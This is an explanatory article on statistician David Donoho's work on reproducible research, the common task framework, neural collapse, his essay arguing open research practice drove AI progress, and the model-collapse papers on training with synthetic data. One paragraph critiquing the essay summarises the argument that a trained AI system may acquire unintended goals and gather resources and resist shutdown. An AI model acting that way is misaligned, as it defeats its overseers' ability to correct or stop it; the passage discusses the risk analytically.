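# David Donoho on AI progress and model collapse: "Data Science at the Singularity" and the synthetic data papers

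## Donoho's career, reproducible research and the common task framework

David Donoho is an American statistician at Stanford University. He studied at Princeton, where John Tukey, a pioneer of modern data analysis, advised his undergraduate thesis, and took his doctorate at Harvard in 1983 under Peter Huber. He was on the Berkeley faculty from 1984 to 1990 and then moved to Stanford. He made his name partly by using wavelets to separate signals from noise. Wavelets are short wave-like functions that add up to a signal or an image. He also helped to develop compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover a signal with a simple structure from far fewer measurements than its size would suggest. He won the Shaw Prize in 2013 and the Gauss Prize in 2018.

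In his 2023 essay "Data Science at the Singularity", Donoho credits the speed of AI progress to what he calls frictionless reproducibility, a state in which anyone can rerun and modify a published computation almost at once. In 2024, he and many co-authors published two papers on model collapse, in which successive models get worse as they learn from earlier models' output. The essay has a long history, going back to a complaint about figures in wavelet papers.

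### Reproducible computational research

Donoho took up reproducible research from Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who made images of the underground from seismic recordings. Claerbout held that the real product of such research was the software that made the image, because the finding was often a set of parameter settings that happened to work on real data. In a project that began in 1990, his group published its books on CD-ROM, and a reader could delete a figure and have the computer rebuild it from scratch.

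Jonathan Buckheit and Donoho, in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995), applied the idea to wavelets. Their case rests on embarrassing stories, most of them about themselves. In one, they spent an 18-hour day on an article with about 30 figures, and the next morning they could not easily tell which of a few hundred sheets of paper matched the settings described in the article. In another, a composite of two incidents, they asked an author for his parameters, but he had forgotten them, and his attempts to remake the published picture had come out ugly. Buckheit and Donoho called this a scandal. Wavelet papers mixed theorems with computations, and readers could check only the proofs.

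They condensed Claerbout's view into a slogan: an article about computational science is "not the scholarship itself, it is merely advertising of the scholarship". The scholarship is the complete software environment and the instructions that generated the figures. People often credit the line to Donoho alone, but the idea is Claerbout's and the wording comes from a joint paper.

WaveLab was the group's attempt to put the slogan into practice. It was a free library of more than 700 files for Matlab, a programming environment for numerical work, and anyone could download it over a telephone line. One directory had a folder for each of the group's articles, containing the code that rebuilt its figures. Other researchers could rerun a calculation, edit it, try it on new data or run a rival method on the same data. Claerbout had written that his approach took little effort beyond learning to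 file one's work systematically. Buckheit and Donoho thought he grossly understated the effort, but they argued that the discipline was worth it because it reduced self-delusion and trained students better.

Fourteen years later, Donoho, Maleki, Rahman and colleagues (2009) wrote more urgently, in *Reproducible Research in Computational Harmonic Analysis*, of a "credibility crisis" in scientific computing, and presented sharing code and data as the necessary response. Victoria Stodden, a co-author of that paper, later measured how often researchers shared theirs. Stodden (2017) reported the results in *Enhancing Reproducibility for Computational Methods*, slides for a meeting at the US National Academies. Her team requested the data and code behind 170 articles in *Science*, obtained them for 36% and got no reply for 26%. For 147 articles in the *Journal of Computational Physics*, the success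 rate was 18%. The team judged 56 of the *Science* articles potentially reproducible, tried to reproduce a random 22 of them, and succeeded with all but one. The main obstacle, at least in *Science*, therefore seems to have been obtaining the data and code.

Donoho's answer to that obstacle was to automate the sharing. In *A Universal Identifier for Computational Results*, Matan Gavish and Donoho (2011) proposed the "verifiable computational result", which is a figure, table or dataset stored permanently at its own web address with a record of the computation that made it. The researcher adds a few keywords to an ordinary script. While the script runs, a plug-in records the inputs, code and outputs of the steps that lead to the result, sends the record to a public or institutional archive, and returns an identifier. The author puts the identifier into the manuscript in place of a picture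 file, and readers can follow it to the computation. Researchers can't declare a result verifiable while withholding the code, because the same step publishes both.

The system existed in software for Matlab, R and Python, with a pilot archive in Stanford's statistics department. Gavish and Donoho acknowledged that any computing platform will probably be extinct within a few decades, so no one can promise that readers will always be able to rerun a program. They thought a readable record of code and values would be worth more in the long run.

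They hoped to use such archives for much more than checking results. Stodden lists some "fantasy searches" that Donoho and Gavish had imagined, including one for every classifier ever applied to a famous leukemia dataset, along with its error rates. The results would be close to a league table, which machine learning already had.

### The common task framework

Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* began as a lecture at Princeton in September 2015, for the centenary of John Tukey's birth, and was published in 2017 with replies from other statisticians. Most of it concerns the dispute over whether data science is anything more than statistics. One short section offers an explanation of why machine learning works, based on what the linguist Mark Liberman had named the common task framework.

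The framework is a research contest with three ingredients: a public training dataset, enrolled competitors and a referee. Each example in the dataset has some measurements and a correct label. (Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples.) The competitors all try to infer a rule that predicts the label from the measurements. The referee runs each submitted rule on held-out data, which the competitors have never seen, and automatically reports a score. The held-out data matter because a rule can do well on its training examples by memorising them. A model's error on held-out real data is its test loss, and lower is better.

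Donoho takes the history from Liberman. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and found it prone to "glamor and deceit", with people admiring theories of language that produced poor translations. His verdict all but ended the work in the United States for decades. A speech and language group at IBM revived it. The group had obtained the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French, so it could compare a program's output with a human translation. By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had adopted the framework for machine translation. DARPA set the challenge for teams of researchers, and the standards institute NIST prepared the hidden data and refereed. Scoring on hidden data was a good defence against Pierce's charge, because an admired theory would still score badly if its translations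 were poor. DARPA went on to use variants for speaker identification, fingerprint recognition and information retrieval, among other problems.

In Liberman's summary of the experience, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, mostly through many small improvements. If a system's error rate starts at 40% and falls by a tenth each year, it is about 14% after ten years, though no single year looks like a breakthrough.

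In his best-known phrase on the subject, Donoho wrote that the "secret sauce" of machine learning is "the combination of a predictive modeling culture together with" the common task framework. The idea of a predictive modeling culture comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 divided data analysts into two cultures. One builds a model of how nature produced the data and draws inferences from it; the other cares only whether its predictions are accurate. When the predictive culture is combined with a contest, everyone tries to improve the same score, so large numbers of people can compete without needing to argue about who won. Donoho adds that a winning prediction rule is essentially ready for use because it has already been tested, but he notes an exception in a footnote. Netflix paid $1 million for the winning entry in its contest to predict customers' choices of films and never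 put the algorithm into service.

He claims more broadly that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. He bases this on observing which fields did well, without a controlled comparison. A field with plenty of labelled data and an agreed measure of success is well suited to contests, but it would suit learning algorithms even if nobody held one.

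Shared benchmarks can also show that fashionable, complex methods do no better than simple ones. A benchmark is one or more fixed datasets with a scoring rule that researchers reuse to compare methods. Donoho recalls a 2008 paper in which he and Jiashun Jin tested a deliberately simple classifier on three standard datasets. The classifier keeps the measurements that differ clearly between the two groups, gives each a weight of plus or minus one, and adds them up. It did as well as far more complex methods, such as boosted decision trees and random forests, and its largest shortfall from the best method on any dataset was smaller than any rival's.

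In a published reply, Heike Hofmann and Susan VanderPlas objected to tying the common task framework to pure prediction. They pointed out that the framework also allows statisticians to enter interpretable models. They worried that a contest judged only on accuracy may favour black boxes, which lack meaningful parameters that would help people find where the predictions are strong or weak. Insurers and engineers often have to know why a model predicts what it does, and an accuracy score does not show this. Donoho had expected future versions of the framework to score things other than predictive accuracy, such as the validity of a study's conclusions. But someone must first turn validity into a number that a referee can compute, which is much harder than counting wrong labels.

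### Neural collapse

In 2020 Donoho joined two younger researchers, Vardan Papyan of Stanford and X. Y. Han of Cornell, in measuring what happens inside neural networks during training. Papyan and Han ran the experiments, Donoho guided their design, and all three worked on the theorems. The image classifiers they studied turn each picture into a long list of numbers, called its last-layer features, and a final linear step uses that list to compute a score for every class. Training error counts the training images that the network gets wrong. Training loss, which training minimises, also penalises low confidence in correct answers, so it can keep falling after the error has reached zero. Practitioners commonly continue training through this late phase.

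Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks. They used seven standard image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the large photo collection ImageNet, and three contest-winning designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), each at a range of learning rates. Training ran for 300 or 350 passes through the data, well beyond the point where the networks classified practically every training image correctly. As it went on, four regularities appeared:

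1. Within each class, the features of different images shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as widely spread as possible.
3. The weights of the final linear step line up with the class means.
4. The network comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean.

The angle follows from a short calculation. If ten classes have equally many images each, subtracting the overall mean from every class mean gives ten vectors that add up to zero. If these vectors all have length 1 and the angle between any two has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is 10 (each vector with itself) plus 90c (each vector with the nine others). This must equal zero, so c = −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. With C classes the cosine is −1/(C − 1), so three class means lie 120 degrees apart and four point to the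 corners of a regular tetrahedron. No wider arrangement is possible, because the average cosine is fixed for vectors of equal length that sum to zero, and pushing one pair apart brings another pair closer together.

Papyan and colleagues also proved that the shrinkage within classes and the symmetric spread of the means are enough to produce the rest. If the features are held fixed in that arrangement, the final-step weights that minimise squared error are the centred class means, up to a common scale. The score for a class therefore depends on the inner product between an image's features and that class mean, and because all the means have the same length, the nearest mean gives the largest inner product. A second theorem gives the same conclusion for cross-entropy, the loss used in the experiments. Neither theorem explains why training should produce the symmetric arrangement.

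The geometry of collapse is well established, but it is less clear whether collapse helps a network perform on new data. Accuracy on test images rose between zero training error and the end of training in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and network, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of about 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three declines came on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, where DenseNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. For each combination, the team had also picked the learning rate with the best test result at the end of training, which favours late improvement. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the basic finding but reports an experiment in which a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, showed collapse on the training images but not on the test images.

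Later theory partly explained why the symmetry appears. One line of work treats the last-layer features as variables that training can set freely, and shows that under standard penalties on size the collapsed arrangement gives the lowest possible loss. Later results cover more realistic networks. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that wide networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, exhibit neural collapse, and a newer proof that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and Transformers. It is not fully settled whether collapse is also optimal in deeper layers or whether a bias towards even simpler, low-rank solutions prevails, a question raised in a 2024 paper cited in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026).

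Neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse, despite the similar name. It happens inside a single network trained on a fixed set of real images and usually accompanies good accuracy, whereas model collapse is a decline from one model to the next.

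## "Data Science at the Singularity": open research practice as the cause of AI progress

Donoho was scathing about machine learning in the abstract of a 2019 talk, published by KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. He granted that the field had focused researchers' energy on prediction challenges, but he thought they barely understood what they had achieved, and he called it "beyond irresponsible" to build a revolution on "such a shaky pseudo-foundation". Four years later, he recommended the field as a model for other sciences.

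In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) argues that empirical machine learning, which judges methods by measured performance on shared tasks, has advanced so quickly because of the way its researchers share their work. He admits he at first found it hard to accept that a whole community could rely on reproducible computations and leaderboards, without theorems. The essay began as a contribution to a 2023 conference session on the next 50 years of data science. The Harvard Data Science Review published it in 2024 with 16 discussions and a rejoinder.

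### The three practices

Donoho's argument starts from three practices: researchers put their datasets online, share code that lets others rerun exactly the same computation, and compete on scored challenges under the common task framework.

These practices were not new in 2023. In Donoho's account, each one became a service during the 2010s that anyone can call with a single line of code, without asking permission. A researcher who hears of a new result can fetch the model from Hugging Face and the code from GitHub, both public repositories, and run a modified version of the experiment within minutes. Under the older standard, a diligent author shared some of the code and data and described the remaining details in the text. Anyone who tried to repeat the work ran into undocumented steps and undisclosed decisions, so experienced researchers tended to distrust results from elsewhere.

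Donoho maintains that a field needs all three practices, and he goes through what happens when one is missing:

| Practices in place | What researchers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data and shared code | A defined task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared data and a challenge | Other people's code to build on | The Netflix Prize; DARPA's biometric challenges |
| Shared code and a challenge | A common dataset | Clinical research on human subjects |

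In exploratory analysis, a researcher reports whatever looked interesting and publishes the data and scripts. Others can rerun the analysis, but nobody has defined what would count as an improvement. Some DARPA contests let competitors keep their methods confidential, so the losers learned the scores but not necessarily the winning method. A narrow win may also come from random tweaks, and the community can't tell if it can't inspect the method. In clinical research, only a few credentialed people see the patients' records, so a rival team can't try its own algorithm on the same records.

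The scored challenge is the ingredient that surprised Donoho. He says he would have predicted in 1995 that data and code sharing would come together by 2023, but he accepted the need for challenges "against my inclinations". He reasons that a score reduces a contribution to one number, which other people can reproduce and try to beat. That gives them a motive to rerun somebody else's work.

Where all three practices are standard, a frictionless research exchange can form, in which researchers constantly share and build on one another's data, code and results. Someone reruns the leading entry, changes a component and posts a higher score, and rivals then do the same with the new entry. Donoho thinks this exchange produces critical review, much as financial exchanges produce prices. It also needs people who care about the work, since a researcher working alone can share everything and have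 no effect.

### Seurat and the deep learning counterfactual

Donoho's example of how fast a method can spread is Seurat, a software package for analyzing single-cell RNA sequencing data, which show which genes are active in individual cells. A paper in a leading journal used Seurat when it was new, and supplied its data and code so cleanly that readers could easily reproduce the results and then run the same analysis on their own experiments. At first, a computational biologist working with Donoho wondered whether to trust the new tool. A few meetings later, the verdict was that Seurat was everywhere and that nobody would take them seriously if they presented their data any other way. Donoho studied Seurat and some of its competitors, and concluded that it won because it was easy to adopt and made attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations".

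Seurat is an odd example to offer for the thesis. Low friction clearly helped it to spread, but Donoho describes no challenge in which it outscored its rivals, so by his own table it belongs with exploratory analysis. A working data scientist made a similar complaint in the comments on *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023), a post on the blog of Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University. The commenter's examples included Prophet, a very popular forecasting package that, according to the commenter, does terribly in accuracy comparisons and is popular because it is easy to use. Donoho agreed, replying that reproducibility delivers steady improvement only where researchers have a defined task and a challenge.

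Donoho's boldest historical claim is that other methods could still have produced many striking improvements if deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) had not taken off in 2012 and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) had not followed in 2017. In the standard account, deep learning's breakthrough came when a network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet image classification contest. Donoho points out that challenges had already driven face, fingerprint and speech recognition from poor results to human-level ones with older technology. He also cites a 2020 paper showing that a cheaper and more explainable image classifier could have matched AlexNet's performance.

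Matching AlexNet is a smaller achievement than matching its descendants. The counterfactual also assumes that our civilisation would have put equivalent resources into the rival methods, including thousands of highly paid hires and billions of dollars' worth of computing, so it depends on money as well as openness.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, also put benchmarking at the centre of the history, but they argue that the field's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models held back work on explainability, ethical harms and environmental efficiency, even as it produced remarkable achievements. If they are right, the contests sped up progress on the leading method but also narrowed the choice of methods. Donoho raises a related worry that researchers may be neglecting decision trees, which suit tabular data, only because the shared code for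 deep learning is more polished.

### The case against the AI singularity

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the time between notable events in history and showed it falling towards zero. Donoho applies the same criterion to the human effort needed to reproduce a computational result. When that effort falls nearly to zero, he argues, so does the time a whole field needs to adopt a better method. He calls this the "reproducibility singularity". In some branches of mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function's behaviour changes abruptly, as when a step function jumps from −1 to 1, so the term doesn't require anything to grow to infinity.

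The change of measure matters more than Donoho acknowledges. Kurzweil measures the time between innovations, whereas Donoho measures the time it takes to copy one. A field could copy instantly and still wait years for something worth copying. Donoho is also inconsistent about the date, proposing in one passage that we are already at the reproducibility singularity and saying in another that it will arrive when researchers can compute automatically on one another's published work. A program would then take an entire published workflow, replace one algorithm with another throughout, and rerun everything. This idea extends the archives of verifiable results that he and Gavish proposed in 2011.

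Automation of this kind is also his answer to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been Alan Turing's assistant. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any human could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to draw attention to the risks of advanced AI, gave the abrupt version the name "hard takeoff". Donoho considers two ways in which a program could improve a workflow without help:

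- It can wrap the workflow, by adding a step that processes the inputs beforehand or the outputs afterwards.
- It can tweak the workflow, by varying settings that nobody has explored and keeping the best combination.

Software already did some of this in 2023, and Donoho allows that it might even produce a hard takeoff in measured performance, but he denies that it would make machines hyper-intelligent. He expects only "incremental bumps", because the search uses up the value of each idea a human has supplied. People would increasingly choose the strategy, such as the type of architecture, and computers would work out the tactics. This seems right about automated search over settings, but as a reply to Good it assumes the point in dispute, since Good was imagining a machine that comes up with the ideas.

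Much of Donoho's remaining case is about motives. He calls the big technology companies "hegemons" and argues that they got free publicity from the talk of singularity and doom after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He says they also gain when investors and politicians believe that only a few corporate labs can do modern AI. Data science has no share price or publicity department, so it lost the credit. Companies may well have profited in this way, but that doesn't affect whether the arguments for AI risk are sound. By Donoho's account, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had been spreading their ideas for many years before ChatGPT.

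Donoho hardly discusses those arguments. He describes the alignment problem as the worry that AI will surpass us and then "be cruel to us", and he dismisses the chain of events leading to disaster as vague without examining any step in it. The usual argument is that training may give a system goals its developers never intended, and that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if it isn't cruel. He doesn't address this, or the difficulty of inferring from tests how a system will behave once people rely on it.

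Donoho also does not discuss people who deliberately use AI to do harm. This omission is awkward because frictionless exchange would spread dangerous capabilities as quickly as useful ones. He comes close to the point in a footnote on nuclear weapons, where he credits the "global diplomatic order" with adding friction to their development through test bans and sanctions.

### The cost of brute scaling

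The main rival explanation of AI progress is what Donoho calls "brutal scaling", improving models mainly by adding computation, data and parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). He accepts that it worked in the decade before 2023 but describes it as a speculative bet that paid off "by amazing luck".

Rich Sutton gave the approach its best-known defence in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 blog post. As Donoho presents it, Sutton wants researchers to apply general methods and ever more computing power instead of their own pet ideas. Donoho's counterexample is the fast Fourier transform, a 1960s algorithm that cut a common calculation on n numbers from about n² operations to about n log n. For a million numbers, that means roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold reduction. He adds that such ideas made possible the consumer products whose sales funded better chips.

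He also objects to the "breathtakingly bad exchange rate" between resources and results. In the published curves he refers to, performance improves with size either logarithmically or as a power law with an exponent close to zero. If error is proportional to N^(−a), where N is the size of the model, halving the error requires a model 2^10 (about 1,000) times as large when a is 0.1, and about a million times as large when a is 0.05.

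From this Donoho concludes that training costs can't rise by another factor of 100 or 1,000 in the next decade, and that brute force is unlikely to bring the gains it did before. He thinks ageing societies will want to spend their savings on medicine and nursing instead. The curves show that improvement is expensive, but not what further improvement is worth to the people paying for it.

### Testing the thesis

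The thesis has no control group, because no one can rerun the 2010s without open research. Computing power also grew enormously as the three practices matured. Donoho estimates that the world had perhaps 10,000 times more of it in 2023 than when the smartphone era began, with a further 1,000-fold gain from better ways of organising computation. One commenter on *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* thought that the key drivers were computing power, larger datasets and the nature of the problems. Donoho answered that challenges had delivered "again and again across decades" without brute scaling. This is decent evidence that challenges help, but it doesn't show how much of the progress since 2012 they explain.

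The protein-prediction contest CASP comes close to testing Donoho's claim. Entrants have competed roughly every two years since 1994 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Donoho says that CASP followed all three practices rigorously and brought gradual improvement. Performance jumped when DeepMind, Google's AI lab, entered with new ideas from machine learning and "overwhelming computational resources". The contest gave DeepMind a well-defined problem and a trusted way to prove its success. But the open practices had been in place for more than two decades without producing the jump, so it must have required something else.

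Evidence on the individual practices is also limited. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) argued that machine learning conferences had made code submission their main answer to poor reproducibility based on "assumed ideals", without studying whether it improves reproducibility.

The leading labs pose a harder problem for Donoho's argument. He concedes that all of them except Meta often withhold their data and models, so outsiders often can't reproduce their work. He treats GPT-4 as a product of the whole language-processing field, with its shared datasets and architectures, and expects the labs' advantage to be temporary because a worldwide community working in the open will narrow it. He quotes a leaked memo in which a staff member at one of the big companies wrote "we have no moat". A defender could add that employees within a large lab share data, code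 and scores privately with one another. That would keep the claim that low friction matters but give up the claim that the research has to be open.

Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher who wrote one of the 16 discussions, strongly agrees with Donoho. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, calls frictionless reproducibility the "primary driver" of progress in machine learning and compares it to distributed optimisation, in which many computers work on one problem and exchange partial results. He opposes demands that machine learning papers include more significance tests and error bars, partly because readers can run the code and decide for themselves. The only requirement he wants is more openness. He is therefore pessimistic about research on closed models, since outsiders who experiment with prompts are only studying someone else's product. He says they can learn only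 a limited amount even from a model with downloadable weights if they don't know what it was trained on.

The leading companies also rely less on scored challenges. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), Recht traces the change through OpenAI's releases. GPT-2 came with fairly standard evaluations, GPT-3 with ones that were harder to pin down, and GPT-4 with "a press release formatted like a paper". He writes that coding agents are now judged by coders' experiences and "managers' fever dreams". *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a study of the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release models, reports that many of these benchmarks are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. The leading companies have therefore loosened all three practices, at least in public, and progress has not slowed. If Donoho means that open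 practice is necessary for fast progress, this is the strongest evidence against him.

Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, welcomes the goal but warns that researchers can be entirely open and still do bad science. He puts much of the blame on incentives. A professor may supervise many students who each want to present several supposed breakthroughs a year, and no lab can make real progress at that rate. Researchers are then tempted to tune a method to one problem and leave some of the tuning out of the paper. Gelman also objects to Donoho's claim that research using all three practices is "truly empirical science" and that other projects fall short. Since the practices are fairly new, almost all earlier science would fail the test.

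Gelman lists all the discussions in a blog post, *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*. Lorena Barba titled hers "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction", and Juliana Freire asked in her title whether the model can scale beyond machine learning. A reader of the post found Donoho naive about the laws that protect medical and educational records, and about companies that gain more from secrecy than from sharing. The reader had also lost interest in many Kaggle contests because organisers hid the meaning of the data behind labels such as Var1 and Var400. The same reader said that Donoho's *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"* (2024) emphasises the social and community side of data science.

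Researchers in other fields have used the essay as practical advice. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends frictionless reproducibility to psychologists as "a superpower", and cites a large replication analysis in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows reproduced. *Human Brain Mapping at the Singularity* introduces the idea to brain-mapping researchers. Fields with that much friction would probably benefit from removing it, whether or not open research practice caused AI progress.

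### The forecasts and the record to December 2026

Donoho's forecast about training costs covers a decade, so it can't fail or succeed completely before 2033. A training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would have to cost $10 billion to break his hundredfold limit. His expectation that brute scaling would stop producing gains already looks doubtful. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organisational investment.

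Donoho's claim that the labs have no lasting advantage has held up better. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind the strongest public ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored highest among them on an index compiled by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Achievements do spread quickly, but the closed labs have kept improving and are still ahead three years after the essay. The chief challenger is also another company rather than the worldwide community of tinkerers that Donoho had in mind, and downloadable weights alone don't let anyone rerun the training.

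The evidence on automation conflicts. The independent evaluator METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It cautiously attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. That is hard to reconcile with the view that AI contributes only incremental bumps, although it doesn't show that AI was choosing the research strategy.

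Google DeepMind's October report fits Donoho's division of labour better. The company found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter from the Anthropic evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

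## "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?": what happens when old data are kept

Language and image models learn largely from material collected on the web, and earlier models now produce a growing share of it. A new model can reproduce the errors in that material and add its own, and later models can then learn both. This is the worry behind model collapse, a term Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Donoho and eleven others asked whether collapse still happens if the old data stay in the training set.

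In the theoretical part of the paper, model collapse means that test loss grows without bound over the generations, however slowly. In each generation, a model is trained and then produces data for the next model. A sequence of models avoids collapse if its test loss stays below some fixed ceiling, even if every later model is worse than the first. No experiment can run for infinitely many generations, so in the experimental part the term means "notably worsening error".

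Most earlier studies had used a scheme called replace, in which each generation of models is trained only on synthetic data from the one before. Under the alternative, accumulate, each generation is trained on the original real data and all the synthetic data so far. Gerstgrasser and colleagues think accumulate is closer to practice, because new material joins the old on the web and training sets keep growing. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Accumulate is still pessimistic in assuming that nobody filters out synthetic data or adds new real data. If each generation adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, only 1% of the total is real by the hundredth generation.

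Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, examined what developers have disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They found that developers reuse some old data and add new web content, and described the "replace" scenario as impractical. Evidence for recent models is thin because companies have mostly stopped publishing such details.

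### The chain of regressions

*Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) supplied the mathematics. It studied the loop in linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the same framework but kept the old data.

The real dataset has T examples. Each consists of d input numbers, x, and a label y = x·w* + noise, where w* is a list of d true weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates the weights by least squares. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and those labels go into the training data for the second model. Test loss is the average squared error on new real examples, minus σ², the error due to noise that no model could predict.

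Let eᵢ be the error that generation i's noise would cause in a regression on that generation's batch alone. Then eᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀEᵢ, where X is the table of inputs and Eᵢ is the list of noise values. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables and T is at least d + 2, the average squared length of eᵢ is σ²d/(T − d − 1). This average increases with the noise variance σ² and the number of weights d, and decreases with the number of examples T.

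Under replace, each model starts from its predecessor's weights and adds a full new error, so after n generations

ŵₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

The errors are independent, so on average their cross terms vanish and their squares add up. The test loss is therefore σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n, which grows linearly with n, as Dohmatob and colleagues had found.

Under accumulate, the new batch is only one nth of the data. Its labels come from the previous model, so without noise the regression on all n batches would simply return that model's weights. Only the new noise can move them, and since it affects one batch in n, it moves them by eₙ/n. The fitted weights are

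ŵₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n.

Squaring turns each 1/i into 1/i², and the test loss becomes σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²). The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, no matter how many terms it has. The loss is therefore never more than about 65% above that of the first model, which was trained on real data alone. It also never falls below the first model's loss, because every later batch repeats that model's error e₁.

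Accumulate also gives each generation more data than replace does, but this does not explain the whole difference. Dohmatob and colleagues pointed out to the team that an intermediate scheme separates the effect of more data from the effect of keeping old data. Generation i trains on T × i examples, as many as under accumulate, but they all come from the model just before it. The larger sample divides the variance of the new noise by i, whereas accumulate divides it by i². The multiplier under the intermediate scheme is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without bound, like log n.

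Suppose that σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, so that σ²d/(T − d − 1) = 10/100 = 0.1. The test losses are then:

| Scheme | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | None |
| Ever larger synthetic datasets | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | None |
| Accumulate | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The middle row counts as collapse under the paper's definition because its loss has no upper bound, although it would take roughly 10⁴³ generations to reach the loss that replace reaches in 100. An upper bound is a clean result to prove, but the lack of one needn't matter to people who train models. *Position* (2025) later pointed out that other definitions of collapse lead to different conclusions about the same regression.

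The ceiling also does not show whether synthetic data are worth having. By generation 100 the accumulated dataset in the example holds 11,100 examples, yet the model is worse than the one trained on the first 111. A model trained on 11,100 real examples would have a loss of about 0.0009, roughly 180 times lower than the generation-100 model's. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues announced the paper online, they cautioned that they did not mean synthetic data were "broadly good for AI systems".

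Dohmatob and colleagues had come close to the result. In a remark in their paper, they said the intermediate scheme uses extra data and training to limit the decline but does not avoid collapse. They added that using data from the intermediate generations could in principle avoid collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out that case, and they say their theory relies heavily on the earlier paper.

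### Experiments with text, molecules and faces

For the main experiment, the team trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each generation was a newly initialised model, which made one pass through its training data and then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The losses after four generations were:

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace |
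|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By generation 10, the GPT-2 model's loss under replace was 2.91. This is cross-entropy loss, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A loss of 1.82 is equivalent to choosing among about 6 equally likely tokens, and 2.91 to choosing among about 18. The text also got worse. By generation 8, the largest Llama under replace was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

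The team also ran the intermediate scheme, and the GPT-2 model's loss was 2.18 at generation 4. The size of the dataset therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between replace and accumulate, and keeping the older data accounts for the rest. Under replace, the loss was much higher when the text was generated at a low sampling temperature, which favours the most likely words. It reached 5.82 by generation 4 and 9.85 by generation 10. Under accumulate, the loss at low temperature was 1.75 at generation 4, almost the same as at the normal temperature.

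Loss fell under accumulate for all four models, which the regression theory does not predict. A likely reason is that the first models hadn't finished learning. One pass through a dataset four times as large means four times as many training steps. In a run on a fifth of the stories, making three passes instead of one cut the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99, which shows how much such small models gain from more steps. The drop in loss under accumulate is therefore weak evidence that the later models learned anything from the synthetic stories.

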